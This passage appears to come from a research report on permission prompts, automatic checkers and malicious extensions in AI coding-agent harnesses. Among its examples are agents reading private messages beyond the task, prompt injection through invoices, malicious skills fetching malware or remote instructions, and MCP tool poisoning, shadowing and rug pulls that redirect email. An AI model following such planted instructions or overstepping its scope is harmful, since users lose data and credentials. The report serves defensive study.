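By contrast, the rule against relying on annotations from untrusted servers is a formal requirement. A harness would break it by skipping the approval prompt because an unknown server had labelled its tool read-only.

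### How harnesses ask and what they remember

Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve individual operations. Claude Code used to ask by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

One approval can also cover much more than one action. A user who trusts a project folder lets Claude Code load that project's settings and hooks, and a user who installs a plugin accepts everything in it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes Claude Code's permission rules, which can allow or deny a tool, command, file path, web domain or MCP server, or make Claude Code ask the user first.

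Harnesses save many of these answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. Many users had also written rules that allow any Python or Node command, which in practice allows almost anything. Wang and colleagues observe that saved approvals accumulate and that no product they reviewed had a principled way to narrow them.

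According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file can't switch on automatic approval or turn off prompts in Claude Code, so a downloaded project can't remove the user's prompts that way.

### How people respond to repeated prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely.

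In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid software testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own computers or projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. That may explain some of the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain the decline.

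Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

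Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group, who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked 39.6%. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the harness asked about.

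Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. Yan counts a call to the airport to confirm a flight as excessive because the task didn't include it. But 88% of the people who decided on every action approved the call, and many may have welcomed the help. The 35% who let the assistant read private messages are harder to explain this way. The comparison between groups is also imperfect, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with standing rules.

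Phones and browsers had these problems before AI agents did. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study in which few phone users noticed or understood the permissions listed before they installed an app. Research from 2010 found that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Research on browser warnings was more encouraging because it found that their effectiveness depended strongly on design.

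### What a better prompt can do

An approval prompt can fail to protect even an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, someone who approves a command to run a setup script sees the script's name but not what it will do.

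Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give the user more information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

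Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original limits and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

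The last prompt includes links to the evidence and an explanation that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Extra information accounts for most of the improvement.

These results probably overstate how well all four prompts work, because someone who knows that harmful requests are common will read more carefully than a user for whom one request in a thousand is harmful. The better prompts also take longer. At 33 seconds each, 50 of them would take nearly half an hour, so they make sense only if the harness requests approval much less often.

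*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, in which fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the important actions. The simulation also supports limiting repeated requests. An attacker who flooded one kind of simulated approver with prompts always succeeded without a limit, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with one.

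The wording of an approval prompt also matters, because the model often writes the explanation and can make a dangerous command sound safe. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the harness show its own warning before the agent's description and reveal any hidden characters in the command. When a skill comes from a stranger, putting the harness's warning first keeps the skill's author from influencing the first thing the user reads.

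### How an automatic checker works

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making an automatic checker the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles a tool call:

1. Calls to read-only tools and edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, as do calls that match the user's narrower permission rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command.
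2. Other calls, including shell commands and calls to MCP tools, go to a classifier, a second model that acts in place of a human approver.
3. The classifier makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, it examines the call again with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

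The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and an instruction hidden in an invoice can't reach it through a tool result. A skill's instructions probably can't reach it either when the model opens them through the shell. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the main model if it finds any.

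This design partly addresses an objection from Wang and colleagues, who argue that an attacker who can manipulate one model may also be able to manipulate the model guarding it. They also note that none of the 21 products has fully automatic approval, and take this as evidence that humans are indispensable. That evidence is weaker now that a leading harness relies on a classifier by default, although the harness still falls back on the user.

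### How often the checker is wrong

Published error rates differ greatly, and they come from different tests. Anthropic tested on real tool calls from its staff, a small set of real actions that went too far, and invented attempts to steal data. In August it added the dangerous commands from its study of software testers and attacks created by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on requests that left the target or scope unclear, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the paper's results.

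| Test of auto mode | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tool calls | 0.4% of 10,000 | Not measured |
| Real actions that went too far | Not measured | 17% of 52 |
| Invented data theft | Not measured | 5.7% of 1,000 |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | Not measured | 11% of 1,053 |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | Not measured | 7% |
| Ambiguous requests, from Ji and colleagues | 19.8% of 111 | 81.0% of 142 |

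The last result covers the whole permission system, and only 160 of the agent's 253 actions reached the classifier. It also comes from April, before Anthropic's later improvements. But it fits Anthropic's account of the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Vague requests lead to more of these errors. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

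Anthropic calls auto mode a clear improvement over having no checks but arguably worse than careful manual approval. Auto mode compares much better with ordinary users' approval decisions. In the tester study, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that it allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The second comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

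A checker can also refer a decision to a user who then makes the wrong choice. In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each action and referred all seven excessive ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Checking what a command does

A classifier may be given a shell command without the contents of the script it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper to run each shell command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the saved copy.

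The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a seemingly ordinary tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval system, 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions. When the model predicted a command's effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but 61.8% of the safe versions were blocked.

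The researchers tested auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the figure doesn't describe Anthropic's product exactly. The comparison with Caper is still useful because Caper used the same OpenAI model and reduced harm to 6.9% when it replaced the classifier inside Claude Code.

Caper would be a good check on the invoice script, because its report would list a password file the script had opened. A script that behaves well during the trial and badly later could still get through, and the tests included no attacker who adapted to Caper. Caper also can't cover the email, since nobody can undo a sent message. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic reviewer too, but in the default sandbox it reviews only requests to go beyond the workspace.

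Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and suggested that a malicious software package might still succeed. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026), a security researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials that August, and the response was that isolation and network limits are the real boundary.

### Training the model to rank instructions

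Model makers also try to train models not to make bad calls in the first place. A model receives the harness's rules, the user's request and a supplier's invoice as one sequence of text, so it has to learn whose instructions to follow. Makers label each part of the text with a ranked role, as in Codex, and train the model on conversations with conflicting instructions, rewarding it for following the higher-ranked one. The model should ordinarily treat text from a tool as information for the task, with no authority of its own.

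Auto mode depends partly on this training. When its scanner finds a suspicious tool result, the model receives a warning to "anchor on what the user actually asked for", but the warning can't force it to comply. When the classifier blocks a call, the model receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

Extensions fit awkwardly into the ranking. A skill's description sits in the system prompt, where the text with the most authority normally goes. If the model opens the skill's instructions through the shell, they arrive as a tool result, which should have very little authority. A stranger's one-line description could therefore have more authority than the instructions it introduces. Similarly, the server's author writes an MCP tool's description, but the harness presents it as part of the model's list of tools.

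A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would be safe from one planted in an invoice, but it couldn't use a skill it had opened through the shell. A useful model has to follow SKILL.md and ignore the instruction in the invoice, even though both may arrive as tool results. Training can teach it to recognise a skill the user has chosen, but the user's choice doesn't show whether the skill's author is honest.

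Training can make models highly resistant to planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With permission checks turned off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With automatic review, none succeeded against the Claude models and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models in the test, so a determined attacker might do better. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer.

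The gap between the two companies' models is a good reason not to let a harness's security depend on training alone, especially if users can switch models. Ranking instructions also doesn't help when the harmful one comes from the user, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials. Wang and colleagues say that relying on the model to follow written policies is like asking it to promise to behave. But training can still be useful without being a security boundary, because each attack the model ignores is one fewer for the checker or the user to catch.

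### The invoice skill's first email

Suppose the invoice skill has produced its table and the agent makes its first request to send email. The likely results depend on what the user asked for and where the address came from:

| Situation | User approval | Automatic check | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User gave the accountant's address and asked the agent to send the table | User approves | Email probably goes out without a prompt | Model sends it |
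| User asked only what is due, but the skill says to send a copy to an outside address | User can refuse after noticing the recipient | Classifier probably blocks it as data theft | Model may refuse, or may follow the skill |
| User asked for the table to go to the accountant, but the address came from a supplier's invoice | User can refuse if the address looks wrong | Classifier can't see where the address came from | Little help, because a false address isn't an instruction |

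In the last situation, a strict classifier might block the email because the user never supplied the address. It would then also block legitimate emails to addresses the agent had looked up in the user's contacts. An approval prompt that showed where the address came from would help the user decide, but the harness would have to track that source, as information-flow systems do.

If the user clicks "don't ask again" on the first request and the harness saves the approval for the whole mail tool, a malicious skill can use that approval the following week. The harness could instead save approval only for sending invoice tables to this accountant, and ask again about any other recipient.

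## Does marketplace review predict how an extension will behave?

Tiers based on review, such as those that follow from Xu and Yan's gates, assume that an extension that has passed review will behave better in use than an unreviewed one. This assumption can fail if reviewers miss harmful content already in the files, or if the extension changes after review. Skill marketplaces have provided a good deal of evidence on both problems since late 2025.

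### How common bad skills are

Published figures mix up vulnerable, suspicious and confirmed malicious skills. A vulnerable skill has an exploitable weakness, often the result of an honest mistake. A suspicious skill matches a pattern that attackers use, though honest developers may use it too. A confirmed malicious skill is one that researchers have examined and judged deliberately harmful.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, mainly measured vulnerability. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short files, skills in other languages and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of these. The term covers malicious code, careless code and merely dangerous patterns, because the scanner can't reliably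 distinguish them. Even an unpinned dependency counts. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because code for testing attacks resembles attack code.

The same paper reports that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but a second study makes that interpretation hard to accept. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills collected from the same two registries a month later. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 of them as suspicious. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its file access, system calls and network traffic. Two researchers then reviewed by hand all 762 skills whose records showed a warning sign. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection, which is about a thirtieth of the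 share with high-severity patterns in the earlier paper.

The number of malicious skills is probably above 157, because nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and each run was limited to 60 seconds. The registries' maintainers later removed all 157, which the paper presents as independent confirmation of its accuracy. The removals are weak support, since a maintainer has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

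Security companies have reported higher shares for ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) covers every skill there at the start of February, with an update two weeks later. Snyk (2026) scanned skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, another directory. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports ESET's much larger count for the first half of the year.

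| Study | Skills examined | Vulnerable or flawed | Suspicious or severe | Confirmed or classed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 8,126 (26.1%) | 5.2% | Not measured |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Not measured | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi (vendor), first audit | 2,857 | Not measured | Not measured | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi (vendor), 16 February | Over 10,700 | Not measured | Not measured | 824 (under 8%) |
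| Snyk (vendor) | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) | 534 (13.4%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| ESET (vendor), from Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Not given | About 25,000 (2.8%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

All the vendors sell security products, and both Koi and Snyk promoted their own scanners in the reports with these figures. The two companies examined ClawHub within days of each other, but Koi reported a share of malicious skills about six times Snyk's. The method may explain part of the gap, because Snyk's reviewers checked only hundreds of skills by hand. Snyk's automatic detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub, close to Koi's share, and most of the malicious skills Koi found relied on such downloads.

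Secondary accounts often lose these distinctions, as do some headlines. Snyk's headline gives 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills, but the results below it show 76 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The 1,467 figure counts skills with any kind of flaw, such as careless handling of a password. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a Cisco figure that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, while Koi counted 824 malicious skills, less than 8% of the marketplace.

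Other counts can't tell us what share of marketplace skills are malicious. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, draws on 35,878 submitted skills, but these don't represent a marketplace because some were submitted by people who already suspected them. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* that Acronis, another vendor, had counted more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills. This is evidence that the problem has continued, but not that it has grown or shrunk.

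The percentages also weight every skill equally, even though a malicious skill does no harm if nobody installs it and one that reaches a popularity list can do more damage than many others combined. None of the studies in the table reports the share of installations that were malicious, which would be a closer measure of a user's risk.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub's high share of malicious skills in February came almost entirely from one campaign. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* dates the campaign's start to 27 January 2026. Attackers published 28 skills over three days and another 386 by 2 February. Koi, which named the campaign ClawHavoc, attributed to it 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi had found.

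The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and automatic updaters. Another 29 had names resembling that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Their professional-looking documentation listed a "prerequisite" that the user or agent had to install first, which was malware. On Windows it came in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners couldn't open. On macOS it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

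Reviewers also have to look for the kinds of attack found in the six malicious skills outside the campaign. Two worked as advertised, but an ordinary search function deep in their code also gave the attacker control of the computer. A user who tested either one would have seen it work. A third, disguised as a weather tool, read the file where the agent kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

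*MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found fake prerequisites in 607 of them (86.3%). It attributes this lack of variety to a few large campaigns and warns that a test built only on such samples would omit most kinds of attack.

The ClawHavoc campaign is evidence in favour of review. At the time, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to Snyk, and nobody checked the skill for security. The campaign's skills were so similar that even a modest check could have stopped most of them.

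### ClawHub after it added scanning

ClawHub then built such a check, which Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes as having four layers. The first matches code files against known dangerous patterns, and the second searches SKILL.md for five kinds of prompt injection. A language model then assesses the skill's metadata, declared permissions and SKILL.md. Finally, VirusTotal looks for known viruses. Penligent, a security company, adds that ClawHub can approve benign skills automatically, mark suspicious ones and block malicious ones, and that it rescans active skills daily.

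Tencent, also a vendor here, found that the system can block attacks like ClawHavoc, in which the malicious command is written openly in the document. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for harmful skills that the marketplace had not blocked and found five on ClawHub between February and May 2026.

An account published two of these skills on 17 May, claiming that they helped macOS users of the TradingView charting service. They used ClawHavoc's method, a fake prerequisite that led through a text-sharing site to password-stealing malware. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other. This is the most damaging finding for the scanners because the method had been public for more than three months and had appeared in over 300 earlier skills.

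A third skill carried the original campaign's malware in a README file. The attacker added 22 megabytes of filler after the malicious text, enough to push the file past the size at which many scanners stop reading. VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. The security company JFrog had disclosed the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The last two delivered no malware. One was presented as an adviser on banks, brokers and currency exchanges, but it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher and instructed the agent to always use the publisher's referral links. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received theirs, and later sell it to outside buyers who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

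OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts, and on 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help to screen skills. We can't calculate a failure rate from these five skills, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many it examined or how many ClawHub had blocked. ClawHub may have blocked hundreds. Unit 42's and Koi's findings are also not fully independent, because Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which now lists a Koi product among its own.

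### Why scanners miss harmful prose

Conventional malware scanners examine code, and many malicious skills contain none. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* explains that the package often only tells the agent to download and run a file from elsewhere. Legitimate skills also include instructions to install extra software, and the wording may be identical. To tell the two apart, a scanner has to check whether the software is real, who publishes it and whether the skill needs it.

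Attackers can also split an attack into several stages. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that downloaded further scripts, which installed a cryptocurrency miner and stole login keys. The malicious code may not appear until two or more stages after the skill itself, so a scanner that reads only the skill can miss it.

A language model can catch more, but it needs the right material and a good description of what to look for. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) warns that simple prompts don't capture the nuances of skill instructions. In the system Tencent describes, the model receives SKILL.md and two kinds of declaration, so it would apparently never see an instruction in a secondary document, although the agent might open that document during a task.

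A malicious skill's stated purpose is often consistent with its instructions as well. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills paired a plausible purpose with a hidden payload. One skill routed users' investment queries, along with their portfolio identifiers and session tokens, through an attacker-controlled server. A finance skill has good reason to contact a server for market data, so comparing its purpose with its instructions may reveal nothing odd. Similarly, nothing is technically wrong with a referral link. The adviser that Unit 42 found is harmful because users expect impartial advice, and a scanner can flag it only if its checks account for that expectation.

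*MalSkillBench* gives error rates for two scanners on a mixture of real and generated malicious skills:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Alarms that were correct | Malicious skills missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 28.5% | 3,602 | 858 |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 56.6% | 631 | 2,542 |

The second scanner raises too many false alarms to be of much use for sorting a marketplace, although it looks far better than the first. The published counts imply that the benchmark held roughly 4,000 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, and that the scanner flagged about 63% of the benign ones. At the same error rates, in a registry of 100,000 skills with the malicious share that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, the scanner would catch about 134 of 160 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 63,000 benign ones. The real number of false alarms could be lower,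 because the benchmark's benign skills may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, but it would have to be far lower before a human could check every alarm.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty. When they used static analysis alone, at most 1.1% of the skills flagged as malicious really were. Running the skills and reviewing the results by hand raised that to 99.6%, but required 4,287 container runs and two people's judgement on 762 cases.

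Snyk reports much better results for its critical-level detectors, which caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Its researchers based the detection rules on behaviour they had seen in real malicious skills, so we would expect high scores on such skills. With only 100 popular skills tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the detectors would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a registry of 100,000 skills, many more than the number of malicious skills in it.

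### Instructions that live somewhere else

Reviewers can't determine how a skill will behave from its files alone if some of its instructions are on a web server. In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated this with a harmless test skill. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR got the skill into popular marketplaces and advertised it. The skill directed the agent to further instructions at a web address, and AIR replaced the content at that address once the skill was in circulation.

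AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but the figure is its own and the company sells security products. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked what he could on GitHub, including the request to add the skill, the review and the file itself. He attributes the result to the time between review and use. Users installed the same file that the scanners approved, so a signature or a pin would have stayed valid throughout. Daily scans of it wouldn't help either. Hoppe's title still described the attack as live in September.

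Hoppe argues that the usual scanners couldn't have caught it. They couldn't have caught the replaced instructions, which didn't exist at the time, but a scanner can recognise that a skill takes instructions from an outside address. Snyk has a detector for skills that fetch content which then controls the agent. It flagged 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. A marketplace could therefore bar such skills from its higher tiers without inconveniencing many honest developers. But the rule would miss about four in five of the malicious skills, and it is hard to apply to a skill whose job is to fetch outside data. The financial adviser on ClawHub fetched its referral links from outside, so its publisher could change them after installation without editing the skill.

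### Cloned skills that turned malicious later

An attacker can also change the skill itself later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a case in which somebody copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name on 2 July 2026. On 5 July the copied skills appeared on skills.sh with their first installs. A reviewer who compared them with the originals that day would have found no difference.

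Malicious code entered the repository containing the skills on 6 July, and the attacker changed the skills themselves on 11 July. The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful instruction was in a setup guide that an agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several of the skills referred to one another, so an agent could start with a harmless planning skill and reach the setup guide. Once the agent followed the instruction, a program searched the computer for login keys, cloud credentials and similar files, and sent what it found to the attacker.

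Popularity would have misled users who relied on it. On the day of the change, the skills ranked eighth on the directory's trending list, with 46,600 displayed installs across six of them. By 2 August, the displayed installs for the family had passed 1.7 million. That total isn't a count of users, because it adds up installs of several related skills, and Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

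The attacker also uploaded two packages with the same kind of malware to PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Outside researchers and an Amazon scanning service identified the first in under two hours, and the second was found within an hour. The skills remained available for 22 days after the change. This shows how much faster defenders can be when many people watch a registry and know what to search for. It doesn't isolate the quality of review, because the Python packages contained the malware itself, while the skills contained an instruction to fetch it.

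Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of the report. Copies may remain in other collections and on users' machines. Zenity Labs is a vendor too, and Zenity (2026) announced a free service for analysing skills on 6 August, four days after the removal.

If a marketplace had reviewed the skills on 5 July and pinned them to the commit it reviewed, as Anthropic does in its community marketplace, it would have kept serving the clean version. The case is therefore an argument against approving a name or a repository, but a much weaker one against approving an exact version.

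### When the harness sees nothing change

The postmark-mcp package is a simpler example. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark delivery service, though the company that runs Postmark was not involved. Fifteen versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16, in September 2025, added an outside address as a hidden recipient of every message.

Most other defences would have had difficulty here. The agent called the tool with the recipient the user wanted, and the server added the second one afterwards, so an approval prompt would have shown nothing unusual. The message left through the server's intended mail service, so a list of allowed domains wouldn't have stopped it. A harness that promoted extensions for a clean history would have had fifteen clean versions to count in this one's favour. Staying on version 1.0.15 would have protected the user, at least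 until the next upgrade, and a reviewer who compared the two versions might have noticed the added address. Reviewers can't compare versions of a server that runs on its operator's machines, and such a server can also change its tool descriptions after a user has approved them.

Pinning in turn depends on the software that installs the extension. Plugin4Shell, a weakness disclosed in September 2026, affected four coding agents that did not verify that the plugin version they had installed was the pinned one. In such a case, the marketplace listing can correctly name the version that reviewers approved, but the user may be running another. To prevent this, a harness has to calculate an identifier from the files it received, compare it with the pin and refuse to load the plugin if they differ. Better review can't replace this check, because the failure happens after review.

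### What would show that higher tiers are safer

Review is good at catching attacks that are undisguised, repeated or already known. It also works well against prolific attackers, such as the one behind over half of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. A marketplace with no checks, like ClawHub in January, would benefit greatly from review.

These findings are reasons to review skills before listing them. To justify giving a reviewed skill more privileges, a marketplace would need to show that skills in its higher tiers cause harm less often than those in its lower tiers. These studies don't make that comparison. Liu, Chen and colleagues excluded official, curated collections from their sample, and the registries they studied didn't vet skills. Koi audited ClawHub before it had tiers.

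The closest evidence is Snyk's comparison of the top 100 skills on skills.sh with all of ClawHub. None of the top 100 triggered the detector for malicious code, compared with 5.3% of ClawHub skills. Skills that handled outside content made up 9% of the top 100 and 17.7% of ClawHub. But Snyk had tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used skills, which partly explains the zero. The two groups also came from different directories. And popularity is a poor substitute for review, as the trending Paperclip copies showed a few months later.

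A better study would have an outside team test skills from each tier without knowing their tiers. The team would need to run the skills, since a second reading of the files would tend to repeat the first reviewers' mistakes. It would also need to repeat the tests over several months and track remote instructions and updates, because a skill that is clean when promoted can change later. The study should count installations as well as skills, and record how long a harmful skill stayed available after somebody reported it.

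The sample would have to be large. If 0.16% of skills are malicious and review makes no difference, a higher tier of 1,000 skills would still have about a 20% chance of containing no malicious ones. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 1,900 skills, and more in practice, because malicious skills arrive in clusters from the same publisher. A vendor with a few hundred certified plugins and no known incidents therefore can't yet show that its certification works. In a marketplace where malicious skills were as common as on ClawHub in early February, about 24 clean skills would be enough.

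If the top tier brings full privileges, a determined attacker also has more reason to aim for it, so rates measured before a harness attaches privileges to a badge may look better than those measured afterwards.

A skill can also cause harm without being malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates a skill's intent from the power it exposes. It cites Koc and colleagues, who compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions and observed that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it grants too much authority. The paper also cites Nöther and colleagues, who found that most of 473 popular skills could be made to carry out a malicious action under some configuration, even though reviewers might correctly certify all of those skills as honest.

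The standard of proof should therefore rise with a skill's privileges. If *p* is the chance that a skill in a given tier causes harm and *d* is the damage its privileges allow, the expected harm is *p* × *d*. Suppose certification lets a skill do ten times as much damage. The certified skill is then safer to install only if review cuts the chance of harm to less than a tenth of its former level. A user may reasonably accept some extra risk for a skill that does more, but can't judge that tradeoff if the marketplace publishes neither *p* nor *d*.

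## Can an untrusted MCP server steer trusted tools?

Even if a marketplace graded every MCP server correctly, tiers would protect a user only if a low-tier server couldn't exploit the privileges of a high-tier one. When both are connected, the model's context contains the unvetted server's text alongside the certified server's tools. If that text can change how the model uses those tools, limiting what each server may do isn't enough to make it safe to mix tiers in one session.

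### How a description can affect another server's tool

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for AI agents, coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a test in which researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. Cursor's agent followed instructions in the tool's description to read a settings file and a private login key and pass both to the tool as an extra input.

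The attack works because the harness gives the model the tool's whole description, while users often see only a short summary. Cursor asked the user to confirm before it ran the adding tool, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the login key was hidden.

In that test the poisoned tool had to run, so a harness could at least have watched its calls closely. Invariant Labs then tried an attack it calls shadowing, which didn't need the poisoned tool to run. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a hostile server with another adding tool. In the adding tool's description, they claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked Cursor to email somebody else, it sent the email to the attacker.

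Shadowing is possible because nothing restricts a tool's description to that tool. A sentence about the email tool carries about the same weight with the model whether it comes from the email server or from an unknown developer's calculator tool. A harness that banned descriptions from mentioning other tools would also block legitimate ones, such as a description that recommends a different tool for text files. Willison treats shadowing as another case of the confused deputy problem.

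### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull, the company's term for changing a tool's description after approval. The agent was connected to a trusted server for reading and sending the user's WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's server whose only tool supplied a random fact of the day.

When the user installed the attacker's server, its tool had a harmless description, and the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description under the same tool name. Under the new description, WhatsApp messages had to go to another number and include earlier chats. Cursor didn't notify the user of the change. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, it sent the attacker's number the chat history it had already loaded.

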